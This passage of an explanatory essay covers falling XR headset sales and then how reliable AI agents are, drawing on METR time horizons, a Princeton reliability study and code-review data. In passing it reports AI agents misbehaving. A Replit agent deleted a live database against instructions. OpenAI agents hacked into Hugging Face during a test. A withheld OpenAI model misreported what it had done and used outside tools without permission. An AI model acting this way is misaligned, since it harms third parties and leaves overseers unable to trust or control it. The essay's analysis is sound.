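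Other estimates of the fall are smaller. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports an 18% drop in virtual reality headsets in the second quarter. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports a 22% fall in mixed-reality headsets, which can also show the real room through cameras, and a 38% fall in purely virtual ones. IDC's count of display glasses rose by 80%, so the combined market grew slightly. The three firms classify devices differently, but all report a decline in headsets.

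Higher prices explain part of this year's decline. Meta raised the price of the Quest 3 and 3S in April because memory chips became more expensive, and IDC says that inflation also discouraged American buyers. But Omdia had already recorded four years of decline before 2026, after a peak during the pandemic.

Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses, has lost about $88 billion since late 2020 (Sims, 2026, *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026*). Meta does not separate the losses on headsets from those on glasses. It cut hundreds of jobs there early in 2026 and now only maintains Horizon Worlds, its main virtual reality app. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, as the company moves money to AI. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had not completely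 given up on virtual reality but would put AI first, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026, *Meta 调整 VR 硬件优先级*).

Apple appears to be retreating faster. MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Lays Off 60 Vision Products Group Employees* (2026) cites reports that Apple had moved most of the Vision Pro team to other projects and then laid off at least 60 people in August. The Vision Pro made up only 2.6% of IDC's mixed-reality category in the second quarter. Samsung Display has also reportedly stopped developing a component for a cheaper version (Mendes, *Component development for cheaper Apple Vision Pro reportedly scrapped*, 2026). That would undermine the forecast in Omdia's *XR Headwear Market Set for Growth From 2027* (2026), which relies on a more affordable Vision Pro to revive headset sales around 2028.

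Valve is still investing in virtual reality. It opened a waiting list for the Steam Frame on 14 September 2026, with prices starting at $1,059, according to VGC's *You can now sign up to order Valve's Steam Frame VR headset* (2026). T3's *Steam Frame finally arrives for pre-order* (2026) describes a 440-gram headset mainly for games. It is too new for its sales to be a reliable measure of demand.

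Shipment figures also don't show how many buyers still use their headsets after six months or a year. In its quarterly results, Meta reports 3.64 billion daily users of its social apps but no comparable figure for headsets.

### Uncomfortable headsets, or too little to do with them?

Small defects could explain why so few people use headsets regularly. An everyday headset has to be comfortable and convenient for nearly everyone, nearly all the time. If each session had a 3% chance of putting the wearer off for good, because of a headache, a flat battery or a virtual room that drifts out of place, only 22% of buyers would still be using the headset after 50 sessions. If the chance fell to 0.3%, 86% would be. Virtual reality would then have its own "march of nines", in which each step cuts the failure rate tenfold.

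But the calculation is the same if the 3% is the chance that the wearer runs out of interesting things to do. Omdia analyst Qiran Ju takes this view, saying that bulky headsets "struggle to demonstrate everyday utility" although the technology is maturing. To settle the dispute, researchers would therefore need to know why buyers stop using their headsets, as well as how quickly.

Sales history favours the demand explanation. Headsets sold best around 2021, when the Quest 2 showed about 20 pixels per degree and many people were stuck at home. The Quest 3 and 3S were better and still fairly affordable, but Omdia found that few owners upgraded to them and the audience did not grow much. If defects had been the main obstacle, better headsets should have helped sales more. However, the newer headsets still lacked variable focus and were not much lighter, so the defects that matter most may have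 remained.

Motion sickness alone is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the experiments that Saredakis and colleagues pooled, 16% of participants dropped out ill. Even if a similar share of the public could never use a headset, most people could, and most have not bought one. Discomfort more broadly could still be the main obstacle, since some participants who finished had milder symptoms. A better test would be to follow buyers who feel no discomfort. If they also stop using their headsets after a few months, making headsets more comfortable would not be enough.

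People with a strong reason to wear a headset seem to accept its faults more readily. Counterpoint Research found that demand has held up better among businesses and governments than among consumers. Businesses and governments use headsets for tasks such as examining virtual copies of real equipment. Counterpoint expects more headsets to be sold for controlling robots remotely and for recording data to train them.

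Training, therapy and simulation also demand less of a headset. Sessions can be short, staff can charge the headset and choose a suitable room, and an employer may pay for it. An office worker who wanted to replace a monitor would have just as strong a reason to wear one, but would need it to be comfortable for eight hours. Abrash described this kind of virtual workspace in 2016 and said it would need all the improvements he had forecast. Comfort may well be the obstacle to using headsets for all-day work.

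The growth of display glasses fits both explanations. Ju says buyers are accepting less immersion in return for "less friction", which suggests that weight and inconvenience matter. But the glasses also have an obvious purpose, since people already watch films and play games on other screens.

On this evidence, lack of demand probably explains more of the weak consumer market than poor reliability does, so headset sales are a poor guide to how hard the last stretch of reliability is. People already pay for car journeys, so a driverless car that is safe enough would have customers, whereas a perfectly comfortable headset might still go unused. Variable focus is a closer parallel with self-driving, because a successful trial came at least nine years before any product. However, Meta could sell headsets without variable focus, while Waymo could not open a driverless service without making its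 cars safe.

Meta's glasses will be a partial test when they go on sale in spring 2027. If people wear them for hours every day, weight was a large part of the problem. Poor sales would be harder to interpret, because the glasses have a narrower field of view and cost $1,300.

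## How reliable AI agents are compared with how capable they are

Two AI agents can both complete 90% of their tasks but fail in different ways. One might do nine kinds of job correctly every time and always fail at a tenth, so its users could learn which job to do themselves. The other might fail one attempt in ten at every kind of job, so its users would have to check everything. A test that runs each task once and reports the average success rate gives both agents the same score.

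### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers can separate the two by setting the same task several times. They call the share of tasks that an agent gets right at least once in k tries pass@k, and the share that it gets right every time pass^k. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds on 90% of tries, the two scores quickly move apart:

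| Tries | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10 | 99.99999999% | 35% |

Each extra try adds a nine to pass@k, even though the agent has not improved. The gain is useful only if something else can pick out the right answer, such as the tests that come with a piece of software. If the agent is issuing refunds, every try affects a customer, so pass^k is the better guide.

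Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports that on tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks were a coin flip, GPT-5 would succeed at least once in six tries on 66% of all the tasks and succeed all six times on 34%. If every attempt at every task were a coin flip, the average success rate would still be 50%, but those figures would be 98% and under 2%.

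### Long tasks and repaired mistakes

The same arithmetic applies within a single long task. If any mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To finish correctly 99% of the time, it would need two more nines of reliability per step, or 99.99%.

A mistake ruins a task only if it isn't corrected. An agent that runs its own code, sees an error message and fixes the faulty line loses a minute or so. Human drivers also survive most of their bad decisions by correcting them in time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps in a 100-step task. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, lasting mistakes fall to 0.1% per step, and it finishes the task correctly 90% of the time. If it repairs 99 in 100, it finishes correctly 99% of the time.

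Agents seem to recover well from obvious faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) inserted failed logins, broken tools and similar faults with a probability of 20%. If every fault had spoiled the run it occurred in, the agents would have kept at most about 80% of their normal success rate. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live results page, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95%.

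Mistakes that produce no error message are harder to repair, because the agent first has to notice them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. They paired successes with failures and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%. The agents scored between 54% and 75%, so they were often poor at telling which of their results were wrong.

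Even so, agents now finish tasks that they could not finish if every mistake made them fail. Suppose a day-long programming task takes 500 actions and an agent succeeds at it half the time. If any uncorrected mistake makes the task fail, the agent leaves only about one mistake uncorrected per 720 actions. It may make many more mistakes and fix them, but a final score does not distinguish agents that make few mistakes from agents that fix most of theirs.

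### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Their idea is broader than the probability of finishing a task without failing. They split it into four dimensions, which they measured with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it asks | How the researchers measured it | Range across 15 agents |
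|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Ran every task five times and compared the results, actions and costs | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Inserted faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Compared stated confidence with success | 0.43–0.84 |
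| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Had an AI model search for violations and rate their severity | 0.77–1.00 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The study also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent acts as an airline's customer service worker, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings or giving refunds.

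The main finding was that success rates rose rapidly over two years while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail.

Some kinds of reliability improved much more than others. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But they did not consistently get better at telling which tasks they had failed. For example, if an agent says it is 80% sure of every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help the user find the wrong answers.

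Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also lowered the agents' success rate more than most real technical faults did. After rewording, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their normal success rate. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. The agents' most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

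### A corrected metric, and whether the lag still holds

The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were, because its formula scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed. After four readers pointed out the mistake, the researchers changed the formula to (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task with five identical results still scores 1, but a four-to-one split now scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

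The best agent now scores 0.87 for consistency. An agent would get that score if all five attempts had the same outcome on 80% of tasks and one of the five differed on the other 20%. Consistent failure also raises the score, so the least successful agent, which completed only 17% of its tasks, still scores 0.80.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that reliability lagged behind capability for these models too. They succeeded noticeably more often than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

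How far reliability lags behind capability depends on the measure. Across the 15 agents, success rates range from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, so reliability appears to vary little. The lag is smaller, but still present, when agents are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The least successful agent's shortfall is about 4.2 times that of the most successful, while the least reliable agent's is about 2.4 times that of the most reliable. The six agents with the highest success rates also have the six highest reliability scores, so the two are clearly related.

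Part of that relationship comes from the scoring. The overall score leaves out safety and averages the other three dimensions. One of these, predictability, is one minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and its result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time and always reported 80% confidence would score 0.84, even if it couldn't tell which tasks it would fail. The three most successful agents, all with success rates close to 80%, score only 0.80 or 0.81 on predictability. So some of the apparent gain in reliability may reflect higher success rates, which strengthens the researchers' case that reliability has lagged.

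This is fairly good evidence of a lag up to mid-2026, on two benchmarks with one setup for each. It is weaker evidence about the end of the year, because the tracker does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or the models that came after it.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study by Google researchers, was designed to find models' lowest level of reliability rather than their highest level of ability. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

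The questions come in 136 families, each with four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family when given several tries. But when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four versions in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Independent errors would account for much of that drop. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The fall from 97% to 86% is therefore not evidence of another defect that single tries had missed, but it does show that a 97% success rate is of little use to someone who needs many correct answers in a row.

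On this exam, more capable models were also much more reliable. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 points for the least consistent. The weaker models could nearly always find the right answer eventually, but not consistently. This is evidence against the idea that reliability hardly improves as models get better, although elementary questions are a much narrower test than customer service or web research.

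Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on these questions than on text and symbols, presumably because a model that misreads a picture keeps reasoning from the same misreading.

Models would make fewer errors on a random sample of easy questions than on this exam, so the exam doesn't measure how often they fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people, and took their first ideas from mistakes that had spread on social media.

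### How long a task an agent can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability. Length here means the time the task takes a skilled person, not the agent. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

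METR mostly uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to human time:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

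Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so nearly all the progress had come on long tasks that the model still failed about half the time. Using a later, larger set of tasks, METR found almost the same 50% horizon, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

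Models soon became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May the longest horizon was about 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January, when it introduced the larger set, that the latest models failed at relatively few of its tasks.

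METR responded with harder tasks, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as much longer and more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

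### What a constant failure rate would mean

Most jobs need a success rate well above 80%, so it would help to know the 99% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a very simple model might supply it. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in human time, and that it never recovers. Its chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of length h, as the amount of a radioactive substance does with each half-life:

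success rate = 2^(−t/h)

To find the horizon for any success rate q, solve for t:

t = h · log₂(1/q)

| Success rate | Time horizon | For a 50% horizon of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | h | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32h | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15h | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145h | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014h | 83 seconds |

Above 90% reliability, each additional nine makes the tasks an agent can handle about ten times shorter. An agent that succeeds half the time on programming tasks that take a person two days could be expected to succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take a person little more than a minute. To gain one nine on tasks of a fixed length, the agent's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, has to become about ten times as long. If horizons keep growing exponentially, each additional nine will take the same amount of time to gain, as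 in Karpathy's march of nines.

The model does not fit the measurements very well. For Claude Opus 4.5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's 27. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) suggested that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer and could not rule out 50% longer, but even a 50% increase would bring Opus 4.5's horizon to only about 40 minutes. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one fitted curve, so this compares two curves and does not test the model directly.

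OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate over the length of a task, doubling the length would square the success rate, so they would have completed only 21% of the longer tasks. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant failure rate would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks. In both months, success fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict.

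The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks seem to vary in the same way. If it failed at the same rate on all of them, it would have a 50% chance of success on each attempt and would almost never succeed six times out of six.

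Mixing easy and hard tasks changes how an agent's success rate falls with task length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon is only 44 minutes, compared with 95 minutes if all tasks had the same failure rate. The hard tasks cause failures early, and the easy ones keep the average success rate up later. The failure rate of a machine with both common and rare faults declines in much the same way, quickly at first and then slowly.

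The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within that range, so a small change in ability can move it a long way.

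The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's curve, extended to 99% with the β implied by its two published horizons (about 0.58), gives seven seconds. On METR's curve, adding one more nine on tasks of a fixed length requires a 50% horizon about 51 times as long, compared with ten times as long in Ord's model. If METR's curve is closer to the truth, the later nines will take much longer to reach than Ord's model implies, but nobody has the data to choose between the curves in this range.

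METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 tasks without a failure to show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, and METR's set has about 230. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that without data at 95% or 99% nobody knows whether the curves will continue. He is right that METR's expectation is an extrapolation, and that a 50% success rate is weak evidence of dependable work. However, an agent whose 50% and 80% horizons both keep growing is becoming more reliable on tasks of a given length.

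### Faulty questions, tidy tasks and missing human baselines

Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit how much reliability it can show. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A perfect agent that failed all 24 faulty tasks would have scored 52%. When the researchers removed these tasks, success rates rose across agents and the agents' confidence looked more accurate, because the old answer key had marked some correct, confident work as wrong. Even one faulty question in a hundred would stop a perfect agent from demonstrating more than 99% reliability.

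Faults in the test software can raise or lower scores. The Princeton team found that agents working on GAIA could read the correct answers in a file stored beside the task, or look them up on websites that had copied the benchmark. Every task that used an Excel spreadsheet failed because some software was missing. The researchers fixed these problems, but 26 tasks are still too few to measure rare failures. By the rule of three, an agent that completed all 26 could still have a failure rate of up to about 11%.

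The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, and quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish a single mistake. That last difference matters most for reliability, because in many real jobs an agent can't always try again. Rabanser and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, a mistake that later steps can't be counted on to undo.

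The benchmark shows which models are better at well-defined programming, so Witkin goes too far in dismissing it. But its time horizons don't measure how long a real job an agent can take over. METR says this itself, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work are far shorter.

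None of these studies establishes how consistent people are. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, so its human baseline leaves out failed attempts. Rabanser and colleagues compare agents only with one another. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that most people can answer, but someone who can count steaming mugs may still miscount them in one picture out of fifty. By contrast, Waymo can compare its crashes with police records of human drivers, and the hospital translation study graded professionals alongside AI. Without similar figures for office work, we can't tell whether an agent that is right 97% of the time is more or less reliable than the person it would replace.

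## Whether AI work resembles driving

An AI agent that gets 97% of its office tasks right can be worth paying for, but that success rate would be far too low for a car at junctions. The history of self-driving is a good guide to AI work only if the two share the features that slowed self-driving down. Errors in traffic can do serious harm and often can't be undone. A car has to decide in a fraction of a second, nobody can check the decision first, and the computer has to fit inside the vehicle. A company that wants to expand needs more cars, and regulators or angry residents can stop them.

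### Mistakes on the road and mistakes in code

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had just lost a series of bets on the spread of driverless taxis, warned against generalizing too much from that example. Driving depends unusually on vigilance, even for human drivers. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the most important thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. Christiano thought most jobs were different. Programmers write tests and think carefully about their code, and they don't have to make a long series of snap judgements without checking their work. He still expected a large gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" throughout machine learning, larger than benchmark scores suggest.

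In his 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy thought production software, which real customers depend on, was like driving. One mistake can open a security hole and leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He therefore expected production code to need its own march of nines. He accepted that failure does less harm in many other jobs, and in "vibe coding", where people let AI write casual programs without inspecting the code.

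Patel compared this with human drivers, who by his figures make a mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. Those two numbers match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, but his main point doesn't depend on them. Agents produce code constantly, so they would get through seven years of work, and make the mistake, much sooner than a person would. Seven years of full-time work is about 14,000 hours, which a thousand copies of an agent would complete in 14 hours even at human speed.

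Christiano and Karpathy are mostly talking about different parts of the same product:

expected harm per task = chance of a mistake × chance that nobody catches it × cost if nobody does

Christiano argues that the second number is low in most jobs. Karpathy argues that the third can be enormous in software, and both claims can be true of the same program.

Ordinary checks are poor at catching some of the most damaging mistakes. *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026), a sceptical essay, cites a test of 200 programming tasks based on real security holes. The best agent's code worked in 72.6% of cases but was secure in only 29%. Those tasks probably overstate how often everyday code is insecure, but a programmer testing whether a program works can easily miss a security hole.

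Agents can also harm people who never agreed to use them. In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, while working on a cybersecurity test, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. A team can often undo a faulty code change within minutes, but it can't take back leaked data. Karpathy's comparison with driving is therefore fair for work that involves private data or live systems. Much of a programmer's other work is closer to Christiano's description.

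### How much common sense comes free

Patel suggested that driving teams spent much of their time building dependable perception and enough common sense for unfamiliar situations, such as somebody waving traffic down a different road. Large language models, and similar models that also accept images, already have much of this. Putting one to work in a new field might then be like moving a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

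Karpathy was not sure how much the newer models could do without task-specific work. He agreed that they generalise better, and that building a system for a single purpose may even be harder, because its ability doesn't come from a more general system. But the models still made many mistakes, and he saw no "magical generalization".

Moving between "cities" can be difficult even within one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose programmers submitted about 44% more changes a month to newer projects once they started using AI. In projects begun before 2022, the gain was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. These figures support Karpathy only indirectly, because the newer projects also used more modern technology and the study measured output rather than reliability.

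Models also often lack the common sense to know when to ask for help. On one benchmark described in *AI's Reliability Gap*, models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when some was missing and they had to ask for it. A driverless car has a similar problem when it doesn't recognise that it needs remote assistance.

Karpathy also thinks software may be harder than driving, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do. Christiano doubts that anyone can rank the two so easily. Evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving feels easy to them, but it could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science.

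*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, gives another reason to expect surprises. Engineers discover some problems only after solving earlier ones. A car has to stay in its lane before anyone can learn how it handles windblown rubbish, and it has to handle rubbish before it can drive far enough to meet many fire crews. One Cruise car, for example, drove into wet concrete. AI agents seem to be similar, since nobody could study how they behave over a day's work while they were failing within minutes.

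### Computers, copies and traffic cones

A car's computer has to be fast and cheap and use little power. In reply to Christiano, one reader put the power consumption of Tesla's self-driving chip at 36 watts. Over ten hours of driving, the chip would use less than 1% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery, but hardware drawing a hundred times as much power would use about 65%. Most AI agents run in data centres and can take minutes to make a decision, so they can use far larger models. Karpathy broadly agreed with Patel about this difference, though he expects some pressure for speed once AI does office work on a large scale.

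He also granted that software spreads much more easily than anything physical, saying that bits are "a million times easier". Running another copy of a model costs little compared with building another robotaxi, so a software company can more easily increase use tenfold. That helps with reliability, because more use exposes more faults. But a new fault spreads as easily as the software does, as Waymo found when one update made its whole fleet worse around school buses.

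Karpathy expects AI work to meet public resistance, like that of the protesters who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them, as well as disputes over law and insurance. In software, employers have so far pushed for adoption instead. He and colleagues cite Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that dismissed engineers who would not adopt AI tools. California could close its freeways to Waymo because driverless cars need the state's permission, whereas a company can usually let an agent write code without asking anyone. Medicine and law, which require a licence to practise, are likely to be more like driving.

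### How an unreliable agent can save time

Suppose a task takes a person an hour. Instructing an agent takes two minutes and checking its work takes eight, and if the result is wrong the person does the whole task by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time in minutes is:

time = 2 + 8 + 60 × (1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, the task takes 40 minutes on average, so an agent that fails half the time already saves a third of the time. The task takes 16 minutes at 90%, 10.6 at 99%, and just over 10 at 99.9%. Raising the success rate beyond 99% saves hardly any time as long as the person keeps checking the work.

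Someone supervising a self-driving car has to watch the road for the whole journey, so an hour's drive takes an hour of attention whether the car is 90% or 99.99% reliable, although the more reliable car may be less tiring to supervise. Nearly all the time saved comes when supervision can stop. This is a large part of why self-driving cars needed such high reliability before they became a taxi service, while people could use coding agents that often failed.

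The same calculation shows when it makes sense to stop checking the agent. Skipping the check saves eight minutes, but every mistake then gets through. If an uncaught mistake costs C minutes, compared with 60 for one caught in time, the break-even point is:

(1 − p) × (C − 60) = 8

At 99% reliability, skipping the check saves time overall only if an uncaught mistake wastes less than about 14 hours on average. At 99.9%, the limit rises to about 134 hours. If mistakes waste ten times as much time, the error rate must be roughly ten times lower for skipping the check to still save time.

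Karpathy's data leak would rank high on this scale. If it took six minutes from each of 100 million people, the total loss would be 10 million hours. An agent whose every mistake was that bad would need about eight nines of reliability. If only one mistake in 10,000 were that bad and the rest did little harm, it would need about four.

Real checks also miss mistakes. A second AI system costs less than a human reviewer but may miss the same mistakes as the first, just as the separately written programs in Butler and Finelli's paper had errors in common.

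Checking can also take nearly as long as doing the work, which leaves little to gain. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a survey of 81,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI. Some worried that having to verify everything defeats the purpose. The essay also cites Pan and colleagues, who found that 68% of agents in real use ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. It concludes that companies can't delegate even moderately complex work without costly oversight. That may be true, but the oversight can still be worth its cost.

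### What happened when AI wrote most of the code

The firm that He and colleagues studied is a good test, because in June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code that colleagues normally review first. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Some of the increase may have had other causes, and the researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by about 46%.

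The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This supports Christiano's view, since the firm got much more work out of imperfect agents without an obvious drop in quality.

But the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The company had started to drop human review without direct evidence of how many nines of reliability its agents had.

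He and colleagues warn that reversals miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Reversals also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If one change in a million caused a catastrophic leak, the study's 196,212 pull requests would have less than a one in five chance of including even one. The results are good evidence about everyday faults, but they can't show whether Karpathy is right to worry about the worst ones.

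AI tools also increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. Autocomplete and two generations of agents together raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

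Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, a single stage of production would follow this formula:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

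A is the work AI supplies and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more or the process changed.

Unreliability causes only part of this bottleneck. People review code partly because they can't trust it, and a dependable agent would remove that work. But someone would still have to decide what to build and when to release it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

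The share of code that AI writes is a still weaker measure of dependability. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production systems in May 2026. The Decoder (2026) reports that the company's leaders put the share above 90% when they included scripts and experimental code. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the typical estimate in a survey of 130 employees was a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic warns that even these figures probably overstate the true gain.

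The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises Google DeepMind's safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The share that engineers delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and people still checked every change before release.

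The 88% is not a failure rate, because engineers may step in when an agent would have managed alone. But it shows that AI can write most of a company's code long before people leave it to work unsupervised. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the lab was progressing faster because AI was helping to build new models, but he still called human oversight essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

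### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and cancelled the launch in late September. According to Mint, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

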